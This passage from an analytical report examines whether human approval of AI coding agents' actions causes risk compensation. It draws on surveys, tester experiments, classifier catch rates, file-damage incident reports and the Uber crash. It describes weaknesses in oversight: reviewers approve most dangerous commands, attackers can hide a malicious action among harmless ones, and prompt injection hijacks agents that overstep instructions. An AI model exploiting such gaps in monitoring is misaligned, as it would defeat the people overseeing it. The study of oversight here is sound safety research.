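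At least one of the last three appeared in 59% of answers. This fits the first prediction of risk compensation, that people with better safeguards will grant more access. But respondents were predicting their own behavior, and the question practically prompted them to name conditions. Among the 90 people who also named the one thing they would most like to fix or add, 32% mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, but only 12% did when asked about improvements.

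The 59% is also weak evidence about approval steps in particular, because approval checkpoints are only one part of the "bounded" group and some respondents wanted limits so that they could stop approving things. One wanted to decide what an agent could access, change, delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action".

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Let the Agent Do It?*, after interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 55.1% said they were more likely to grant a request when safeguards constrained risky actions, while 82.2% said the same about a controlled or isolated environment and 81.3% about clearly limited access. Three interviewees also paid less attention to requests when the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment. Developers seem to respond more strongly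 to containment than to supervision. This is sensible because containment still works after a reviewer makes a mistake.

Many also ruled out certain kinds of access entirely, with 61.7% saying they would never allow access to sensitive data and 56.1% saying the same of administrator privileges. These refusals would limit compensation if people kept to them, but the settings data give some reason to doubt that they do. A rule that permits any Python command may let an agent read every file its user can read, unless something else blocks it. A developer could therefore refuse access to sensitive data in principle but grant it with one line in a settings file.

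### Do developers with safeguards grant more?

Wu and colleagues also compared the safeguards respondents said they used with how independently they said they let agents work. Of the respondents, 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, 53% restricted the agent's access, and 50% required extra human review of high-risk changes. If safeguards make developers bolder, those who use them should let agents work more independently. The researchers tested 110 pairings of a safeguard with a kind of task and found no statistically significant link in any of them.

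This is evidence against a large and general effect, but a modest one could have gone undetected. By a rough calculation, if only one of the 110 links were real, its correlation would have to be about 0.25 to be distinguishable from chance in a sample this size.

A more serious problem is that cautious developers may both use more safeguards and grant less autonomy. For example, cautious developers might all use safeguards and give agents an autonomy rating of 3, but would give them only a 2 without safeguards. Bold developers might give agents a 3 without using any safeguards. A survey would then show no link between safeguards and autonomy, even though safeguards had raised autonomy by one point for everyone who used them.

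The survey was cross-sectional, with each person questioned once. A developer who set up approval in March and felt safe enough to widen access in April would look the same in September as one who widened access in March, became alarmed and set up approval in April, but only the first is a case of risk compensation. Everyone in the sample already used agents, so the survey could not detect whether approval steps had led people or companies to start using them.

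In a different set of comparisons, developers who granted more autonomy did more often approve the agent's actions without close review. This was true in 48 of 77 pairings of a kind of task with a kind of action, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.43. In planning, architecture and security work, the correlation appeared for all seven kinds of action, including running destructive commands and reading secret files, but in documentation and research it appeared for none.

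The agents with the most freedom may therefore get the least checking when they ask for approval. This counts against the idea that people will make up for wider access with closer review, but it isn't evidence that the approval step caused the wider access. Trust in the agent, a heavy workload or an easy-going temperament could lead people both to give agents more freedom and to check them less. The two questions also overlap, since letting an agent work independently partly means not examining each thing it does. And it is reasonable to approve a familiar, harmless command quickly.

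Other results in the survey fit poorly with the idea that developers are careless because they feel safe. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might have affected both what they had heard and how casually they approved actions. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported more casual approval than others for six of the seven kinds of action. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were about as likely as the rest to often approve some kind of action without close review (61% against 67%, a difference that could easily be chance).

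### How much work agents do

There are better figures for the volume of work, at least for finished work. Anthropic reports 25% more pull requests among auto mode users, but that figure comes from comparing two kinds of checking, so it doesn't show how checking compares with no checking.

Microsoft's figures come from a more careful study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), which examined the company's rollout of Claude Code and a rival, GitHub Copilot CLI, between January and April 2026. The researchers used colleagues who had used neither tool as a comparison to predict how many pull requests early adopters would have completed without the tools. The adopters completed 24% more than predicted, with a plausible range of 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to a false rollout date in October 2025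 and, as expected, found no effect.

The researchers also compared each engineer's output across weeks. Engineers completed 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks without them, and 50% more in weeks when they used them on five or more days. The researchers do not treat this comparison as proof that the tools caused the increase, because engineers may have used agents most in weeks when their tasks suited agents. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI tools.

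The study shows that agents can raise output, but it did not compare engineers with and without approval prompts. Agent use may also spread for reasons that don't depend on engineers feeling protected by an approval step. An engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI in a given week more than tripled when over a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had recently used it, and rose by 82% when the engineer's own manager had. Engineers may copy their colleagues, take cues from their managers, or just resemble the people around them.

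Skill is another rival explanation, because people who know exactly what they want can give an agent more work at once, however well protected they feel. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each instruction led to about five actions by the agent when the user seemed new to the subject, and about 12 when the user seemed expert. Some of the difference reflects the tasks that experts choose, but each step up a five-point scale of expertise was still associated with 9% more actions after Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model.

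The kind of work people gave the agent also changed over the same seven months. The share of sessions used to deploy, configure or run software rose from 14% to 21%, while the share used to fix broken code fell from 33% to 19%. A mistake in a running system can do more harm than one in a draft, so losses per mistake may have grown along with the volume of work.

Growth of this size would matter if an approval step had caused it. In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers caught about 14% of dangerous commands. If reviewers stop only that share of harm, a 16% increase in exposure cancels the benefit of review. But pull requests are a poor measure of exposure, because one might take an agent ten commands and another a thousand, and an agent can delete a database without producing a pull request.

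### How approval slows agents down

An approval step directly reduces agent use, because the agent has to wait for an answer and a person has to stop work to give one. This reduction, called the friction effect, works in the opposite direction to risk compensation.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how much automated review reduces interruptions with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within limits that required no approval. Manual approval would have interrupted a person for each of the other 720, but automated review did so for only three.

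Suppose an agent takes a minute over each action and needs approval for one action in ten, and its user takes five minutes to notice and answer. Ten actions now take 15 minutes instead of ten, so the agent does a third less work in a day. If the user also stops half of the harm, total harm falls to a third of its level without approval, rather than the half that the designers expected. The offset is minus 33%, because the delay makes the reduction in harm a third larger than planned. If the company then switches to an automated check that is equally accurate but answers at once, harm rises by 50%, because the agent returns to full speed.

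Approval requests cause the longest delays when nobody is there to answer them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site about three customers, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. With manual approval, it could have stopped at its first request and waited for him to wake up. Across all use of Claude Code, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, but it doesn't necessarily do nine times as much work.

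Manual approval slows work down, so volume should rise when a company drops it. Such a rise therefore doesn't support the idea that approval had been increasing volume. But the friction can also lead people to remove the safeguard. Anthropic describes two ways to avoid the prompts: a sandbox, which isolates the agent from anything it could damage, and a setting that skips all permission checks. The sandbox is safer but takes effort to set up and maintain, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to skip the checks instead.

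Friction can also slow each agent in a company while compensation increases the number of agents it runs. Suppose a company would run ten agents without approval, each taking 100 actions a day. With approval, each agent takes only 67, but managers feel safe enough to run 20. The company's total would rise from 1,000 actions a day to 1,340, but developers' reports and individual users' records would show only the slowdown.

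### What organizations decide

Evidence about organizations' own decisions is limited. Several surveys have asked companies how they supervise agents, but the published results do not show what those companies would have done without human approval.

The most detailed study is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 agents in use or on trial. Among those who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The interviewed teams also limited their agents' access. Some agents could read a live system but not change it, and 16 of the 20 teams largely fixed their agents' steps in advance.

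These companies combined human checks with tight limits on their agents, which looks more like general caution than like taking more risk because safeguards were in place. But the teams often started with agents for their own employees, partly because people could oversee them more easily there. Oversight may therefore have helped get agents into use at all, within narrow limits. The data are from April to November 2025, and much more capable models have appeared since.

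Surveys of executives are broader but less informative. A survey of 545 senior executives by HFS Research and the consulting firm Genpact found that nearly 80% of companies still required human approval for key decisions. In a Deloitte survey, about 80% of organizations lacked mature controls on agents, such as clear rules about which decisions need human approval, yet 74% expected to be using agents at least moderately by 2027. These findings are compatible, because a company can require approval without having settled which decisions need it. Companies that expand their use of agents before settling those rules probably do so for reasons other than the safeguard, though even a vague promise of human approval might reassure a board.

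Executives' attitudes can also change quickly. PYMNTS (2026) reports that 98.3% of the chief product officers it surveyed in August 2025 refused to give agents meaningful autonomy, but that share fell to 63.3% by November. The figures don't show whether the drop resulted from better safeguards, better models, competitors' announcements or a different mix of respondents.

The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, commissioned by the company Token Security. The survey offers two hints about how agents' access may grow. First, 53% of organizations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and required human review of riskier ones. When an agent exceeded its permitted scope, 38% required human approval and only 11% blocked the action automatically. Unlike an automatic block, an approval request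 gives someone the chance to extend the agent's access. Second, only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Old agents can keep their permissions for years, so the total access an organization gives its agents may grow without anyone deciding that it should.

The clearest accounts of actual decisions are in Vorwerck's article, which is marketing for auto mode. At Nuro, engineers disliked answering approval prompts, but skipping them was "too dangerous to sanction" for security and legal reasons. One engineer had begun building a substitute that approved routine actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person. After auto mode arrived, the company began running agents overnight. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, says auto mode made its standard development process possible. Its platform engineering manager credits monitoring data and standard workflows for much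 of the company's confidence.

At both companies a safeguard led to wider use, as the theory predicts, but the safeguard was an automated check that replaced human approval, which had been limiting use. Human approval is still used for the riskiest work. At Gusto, a business software company, one engineer switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each of the agent's actions himself. If he would otherwise keep the agent off those systems, it has access only because of the approval step, and any harm he fails to catch counts towards an offset. If he would give it access anyway, his checking only reduces the harm.

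## How closely people review what agents ask to do

Claude Code users approve almost every request the agent makes. Anthropic put the share at 93% in its engineering report on auto mode and at 97% by August 2026. Rates this high may mean that people approve out of habit, but they could also mean that few requests deserve a refusal. Experiments are more informative because the researchers know which requests were bad, and some also give clues about why people miss the bad ones.

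### What approval rates show

Suppose a developer reviews 1,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful. A careful developer might refuse those 10 and another 20 that are harmless but unnecessary. A careless developer who refuses 30 at random would stop, on average, fewer than one of the harmful requests. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careful developer has a catch rate of 100% and the careless one about 3%.

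Even a good check will approve almost every action an agent requests if almost all of them are safe. When Anthropic ran auto mode on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of them.

Users refuse 39% of plans, so they are willing to push back. But a plan contains many decisions, and refusing a plan is a normal way to ask for changes. There is much less to disagree with in a request to run the project's tests. Users may refuse plans more often because they read them more closely, because plans have more wrong with them, or both. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, since users may have become less attentive or newer models may make fewer bad requests.

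### What fatigue, overload and compensation predict

People might review badly because they are tired of answering requests, because they have too much to review, or because they feel protected. Compensation here means relaxing because of some other protection, such as a sandbox, automated tests or a set of rules. The three explanations make different predictions:

| | Fatigue | Overload | Compensation |
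|---|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny falls with | Requests already answered | Work still waiting | Feeling of protection |
| First request of the day | Careful | Careless if the queue is long | Careless if the reviewer trusts another safeguard |
| After a rest | Scrutiny recovers | It recovers only if the queue has shortened | No change |
| After adding a safeguard that also cuts the number of requests | More careful | More careful | Less careful |

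The last row offers the best test because compensation predicts the opposite of the other two. Growing trust in the agent is another possibility. It looks much like fatigue because both can build up with each harmless request, but a visible mistake should reduce trust without relieving fatigue.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave these commands to auto mode's classifier.

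| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so if both had checked every command, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%. A person who saw only the few commands that a classifier flagged as doubtful might review them more carefully.

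Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. By the break-even formula, a 20% rise in exposure would cancel the benefit of review early in a session, and a 5% rise would cancel it later.

This decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue may not explain all of it. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the dangerous command. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly people who clicked quickly, they may have been less careful from the start.

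Fatigue also cannot explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared about a project that wasn't theirs. They may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, which would be a form of risk compensation. All the testers worked in a test environment, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have been more careful elsewhere.

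Developers working on their own code might do better than the testers because they have more to lose. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder, and real dangerous commands are often less obvious than those in the test. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, which it published when it announced that auto mode would become the default. In an earlier, more cautious report, Anthropic said that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

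An attacker could exploit tired reviewers by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 requests. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent only 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. The rates in Anthropic's experiment suggest that the simulated reviewer, who makes no errors at first, is far too accurate to be realistic.

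### How visible mistakes affect attention

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave people more time and a clearer reason to check. Thirty-six participants who knew at least basic Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two its code had an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in two its code passed the tests but had a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

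Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but often only by rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases they produced output that revealed the defect, but they didn't recognize it.

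Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. Reviewers therefore miss some errors because they lack the knowledge to catch them, and rest or a shorter queue would not help with those.

Fatigue does not explain the results over time well. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but several participants said that learning of a failure made them check more carefully.

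The effect of a visible failure may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Such a rapid change looks more like returning trust than tiredness, although the second figure comes from only six people and the researchers call the finding suggestive.

One participant assumed the code was correct because it had passed the tests. This is what compensation would look like, with one safeguard leading someone to neglect another. But every participant had the tests, so there is no way to know whether people would have read the code more closely without them.

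### What developers and incident reports say

In the survey of developers by Salerno and colleagues, about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

Their interviews contain examples of all three explanations. One developer was concerned about permissions at first, but the requests all looked similar and, the developer said, "after that, I stopped caring". Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, would read nothing, test the result and ship it. The three interviewees who paid less attention in controlled environments were compensating, though this may have been sensible. If a sandbox removes 90% of the potential loss and the reviewer's catch rate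 falls from 50% to 20%, losses still fall by 84%.

Many developers also say they review some requests more carefully than others. About 77% report doing so when a request involves writing or deleting something or gaining higher privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. If dangerous requests usually look dangerous, someone who skims the rest could still catch most of the dangerous ones. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the commands that were supposed to look dangerous, which gives some reason to doubt this. Self-reports are also limited because people cannot report warnings they failed to notice.

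For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 identified a weakness. The researchers judged that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of the 290.

In 80 of those 105 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, so there was no prompt for them to misread. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the hundreds of requests that a session can produce, which would mean the cause was fatigue or irritation. The reports rarely show what the users were thinking, though, and some users may have felt safe because they had backups.

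In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. In another case, Codex asked its user to approve a chain of shell commands to replace one word in a file. Even a rested reviewer with plenty of time and no other protection to rely on could have approved either request.

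These reports can't be used to estimate a catch rate, because people post about the files they lost but seldom about the commands they refused. But the reports suggest that measuring attention to approval prompts misses much of the problem, since the largest group of review failures happened after users had turned the prompts off.

### Reviews of finished code

Pull requests leave a public record of comments and decisions, so researchers can study how people review finished code without relying on their memories. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, compared pull requests from the same open-source projects over the same period. The differences were largest among contributors who had no earlier code in the project:

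| Merged pull requests | Comments | Reviews | Days to merge | No feedback from another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New contributor with AI | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 87% |
| New contributor without AI | 2.99 | 5.52 | 3.68 | 23% |
| Agent's own account | 3.25 | 3.21 | 2.42 | 2% |

Projects merged the AI-assisted changes about 20 times faster and with far less discussion. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may use AI for easier tasks, which need less review. Some contributors may also have had permission to merge their own work. In the last row, people nearly always commented on pull requests from agents' own accounts and rejected about 45% of them, which is evidence against a general tendency to approve AI code with little review.

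Other comparisons find more review of AI-generated code than of human-written code, but this may not reflect closer human attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. More rounds could mean closer attention or worse code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that agent-written pull requests were slightly more likely to be reviewed than human-written ones in the same projects. But AI tools alone reviewed 58% of the agent-written pull requests that received a review, and people alone reviewed only 8%, compared with 25% for human-written ones. Counting AI and human reviews together would therefore exaggerate how much human attention agents' code receives.

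Following the same reviewers over time comes closer to testing for fatigue. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests during seven months of 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and the share asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between each person's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

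Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the agents' work had improved, and the researchers accept that they cannot rule this out without a measure of code quality. They also found that the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which would fit overload if the reviewers' queues had lengthened. Their data don't cover how protected the reviewers felt.

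Adding a check can create more work for reviewers. In February 2025 GitHub introduced an AI tool that comments on pull requests, though a human maintainer still decides whether to merge them. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, used its introduction as a natural experiment. Submissions and maintainers' workload both rose sharply after projects adopted the tool. People later submitted less, but automated accounts, most of them simple programs rather than AI agents, continued to submit more. Human contributions got through review faster than before, while automated ones took longer.

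A new safeguard led to more submissions in this case, as risk compensation predicts, but probably for other reasons. Xu and colleagues expected contributors to submit more because feedback would be instant and predictable, which doesn't depend on anyone feeling protected. The result is better evidence that a safeguard can overload the maintainers who review submissions than it is of risk compensation. Like the busy reviewer in *Queue & AI*, maintainers may then let more moderate-risk changes through unexamined.

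### People who wrote their own rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the result closest to risk compensation. The experiment varied people's safeguards as well as the number of requests they saw, so it is relevant to the last row of the table of predictions. Yan ran it to find out which permission design works best for ordinary users, not to test for compensation.

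The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each spent about 11 minutes supervising a simulated assistant through a day of emails, errands and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven were needed for its assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven went beyond those tasks: calling the airport, buying travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages and announcing the trip publicly.

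Yan compared three designs:

- Approving everything: participants allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- Automated filter: an AI model had decided in advance that eight actions could go ahead, and participants decided on the other ten, which included all seven out-of-task actions.
- Own rules: before the day began, participants chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

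| | Approving everything | Automated filter | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval of out-of-task requests | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Out-of-task actions carried out | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Seconds per request | 7.9 | 12.0 | 9.0 |

People who had written rules approved two-thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about, and they had the highest approval rate of the three groups for each of the seven actions. Their rules gave them little protection because they chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140. Participants in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 out-of-task actions that went ahead.

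The number of requests doesn't explain the result. The people with 18 requests were the strictest, although fatigue or overload should have made them the least careful. The filter and rules groups saw about the same number of requests but differed by about 20 percentage points. Fatigue may still matter over a working day, since 11 minutes is too short to make people very tired.

Compensation predicts the right direction, since participants who had set up rules may have felt that they had already dealt with the danger. However, people in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between groups. If the rules had made people feel safer, those ratings would probably show it, although feeling in control is not quite the same as feeling protected. The rules group didn't rush either. They spent slightly longer on each request than the people who approved everything,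 though the average for the people who approved everything includes more routine requests.

The gap could have other explanations. Someone who chooses "ask me first" for spending has already accepted that some spending is fine, and may review each request with that in mind. The filter group knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so each request also served as a warning.

The rules people chose also affect the comparison of approval rates. Participants who chose "never" for private data did not see those requests, so they could not refuse them. This explains some of the gap but not most of it. Of all out-of-task actions, including those the rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60.4% went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40.3% among people asked to approve every action.

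Not everyone was randomly assigned to a group, either. Yan recruited some participants later and put them all in the rules group, which was short of people. Among the 94 participants from the original random assignment, the rules group blocked 25 percentage points less than the people who approved everything, with a plausible range of 10 to 40. But only 16 of those 94 were in the rules group, far fewer than an even split would normally produce. Some people may have given up when they had to write rules. If the most cautious people were the most likely to leave, the measured gap would be larger than the true one.

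An out-of-task action is also not necessarily harmful. Of the people who approved everything, 88% let the assistant call the airport, and many travellers would be glad of the help. The rules group did about as well as the filter group when measured against the preferences participants had stated before the simulation. However, participants in the rules group received 56 requests for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

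All three groups had some form of approval step, so the experiment cannot show how much of that step's benefit people lose by relaxing. At most, it shows that adding one safeguard can make people apply another less strictly. The participants also wrote the rules themselves, whereas in a company an administrator often writes them and a developer answers the requests. That developer might not know the rules exist, or might trust them even more than rules he wrote himself.

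## Whether total harm has risen or fallen so far

Total harm from AI agents has probably risen since 2025 because organizations use far more of them. The rise alone isn't evidence that approval steps backfired, since harm might have risen even more without them. Nobody has published a comparison of total harm with and without human approval. However, measured catch rates show how much growth in use would cancel the benefit of approval, and a few accidents show what organizations did when they relied on a person to step in.

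### What the measured catch rates imply

The table applies the break-even formula, 1/(1 − c), to the catch rates of the testers and the auto mode classifier in Anthropic's experiment, and to the classifier's catch rates in two other tests.

| Check | Catch rate | Exposure that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 13.6% | 1.16 times |
| Classifier, same commands | 89% | 9 times |
| Classifier, 52 real cases of Claude overstepping | 83% | 6 times |
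| Classifier, artificial attacks | 93% | 14 times |

The attacks in the last row came from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted them into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier, cutting its miss rate from 12% to 7%. It warns that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use. The improvement raised the break-even point from about 8 times to 14 times. If the human testers' miss rate had also fallen by five percentage points, their break-even point would have risen only from 1.16 times to 1.23 times.

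With 1,053 testers, chance makes little difference to the human figure. The plausible range for the catch rate is about 11.5% to 15.7%, so exposure would have to grow by 13% to 19%. The assumptions behind the calculation matter much more:

- Real harm resembles the test. Developers may protect their own code better than testers protect someone else's. If they stop half of the harm, exposure has to double.
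- Reviewers stop the same share of large losses as of small ones. If they notice a deleted database but miss a trivial mistake, the rate by number of commands understates the benefit.
- The catch rate holds as use grows. The testers' rate fell to about 5% after 50 prompts, so extra requests to the same reviewer would get even less protection.
- Every action goes through the check. If a quarter of the exposure bypasses it, the break-even growth for human review falls from 16% to 11%, and the classifier's break-even point falls from nine times to three.
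- Without prompts, people would not have checked the agent's work in some other way.

Agent use has grown by much more than 16% at many companies, but only growth caused by the approval step counts towards the offset. Suppose a company's exposure doubles from 100 units to 200 after it introduces approval. If exposure would have reached 180 anyway, the step raised it by 11%, and harm is still slightly lower than it would have been without approval. If exposure would have reached only 160, the step raised it by 25%, and harm is higher.

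A weak safeguard can also have an alarmingly large offset while changing total harm little. If human reviewers stop 13.6% of harm and exposure grows by 30% as a result, the offset is about 190%, but total harm rises by only 12%. The offset is so large because it is measured against the small share of harm that the reviewers stop.

### Serious harm in Claude Code sessions

Anthropic has also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. Overwriting a temporary file on the user's own computer would score 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking all of a company's source code 10. The model also graded how explicitly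 the user had asked for the action.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least severity level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

At these rates, 1,000 flagged sessions with manual approval would include 63 with serious unintended harm, while 1,000 in auto mode would include 24. Auto mode would need about 2.6 times as many flagged sessions to reach the same number of harmful ones.

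The 25% rise in pull requests among auto mode users is weak evidence about whether total harm has risen or fallen. If sessions also rose by 25%, auto mode would produce 30 harmful ones, still fewer than half of the 63. But Anthropic measured the output of Team and Enterprise customers, while the harm figures come from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Pull requests are also a poor measure of exposure, and people using auto mode may give the agent access to more valuable systems.

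Whether the 2.6-fold difference holds across all sessions depends on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode, which Anthropic didn't report. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode. If the systems flag 1,000 sessions in each, the totals are 63 for manual mode and 24 for auto mode. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, auto mode has the higher total, 72 to 63.

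Users also chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for dangerous work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Suppose serious harm occurs, in either mode, in 10% of flagged sessions that involve live systems and 1% of the others. If 59% of the manual sessions but only 16% of the auto mode sessions involved live systems, the rates of serious harm would be 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, even if the two checks worked equally well. The bias could also go the other way if cautious developers preferred manual approval and gave their agents safer tasks.

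Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may never have triggered an approval prompt, because many users have saved rules that let the agent run any Python command without asking. Anthropic explains that auto mode suspends rules this broad, so the classifier still checks the commands, but manual mode applies them. Part of the gap may therefore come from the rules people had saved rather than from how well they reviewed requests.

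The grading adds more uncertainty. A model labeled which sessions were harmful, and it may miss the same kinds of harm as the classifier, which is also a model. That would make auto mode look safer than it is. The grader also had to determine whether a user who clicked "yes" on a vague prompt had explicitly asked for what followed.

The gap between manual approval and auto mode is smaller in real use than the experiment would predict. In the experiment, the testers let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the classifier 11%, nearly an eightfold difference. At that ratio, a 6.3% rate with manual approval would correspond to about 0.8% in auto mode, but the actual figure was 2.4%. People may have given the agent riskier work in auto mode because they felt protected. If that explained the whole discrepancy, the riskier work would have offset about 29% of the expected reduction. But the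 discrepancy could also arise without any change in behaviour if people and the classifier differ less in real use than in the experiment.

Even a perfect version of this comparison could show that auto mode prevents more harm than manual approval, but not whether manual approval prevents more harm than having no check. In mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with the prompts off, and Anthropic gave no harm rate for those sessions. If human approval stopped 13.6% of harm and nothing else differed, the rate without it would be about 7.3%, only one percentage point higher than with it.

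One test commissioned by Anthropic included a condition with no check, though it tested automated safeguards rather than human approval. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack coding agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material they read. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, 19% of the attacks succeeded without checks and 5.8% succeeded with Auto-review. Attacks would have to become 3.3 times as frequent to cancel that benefit. Against Anthropic's latest models, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without checks, and none succeeded in auto mode. The choice of model made a much bigger difference than the check, so an organization that adopts a better model and a new safeguard at the same time could easily credit the safeguard with an improvement that came from the model.

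### The operator in Uber's test car

Investigators have examined the March 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in far more detail than any incident involving an AI agent. A human operator was supervising the automated car when it killed a pedestrian, and prosecutors later charged the operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what happened.

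The car drove itself, and its operator was supposed to watch the road with her hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake. She was also expected to record unusual events on a tablet and take over in an emergency. Her supervision was a weaker safeguard than an approval step, because the car acted unless she intervened. But Uber relied on her much as a company relies on someone who approves an agent's commands.

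The operator spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the system never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because the software was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

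Uber had weakened or removed three other protections:

- Emergency braking: when the software detected a hazard that required hard braking, it waited a second to check that the hazard was real and give the operator time to act. It didn't alert her during that second. If the hardest braking it was allowed to use could not prevent the crash, it slowed the car only gradually.
- The manufacturer's safety system: Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations they avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly.
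- The second operator: until autumn 2017 another employee sat in the passenger seat and recorded events. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver.

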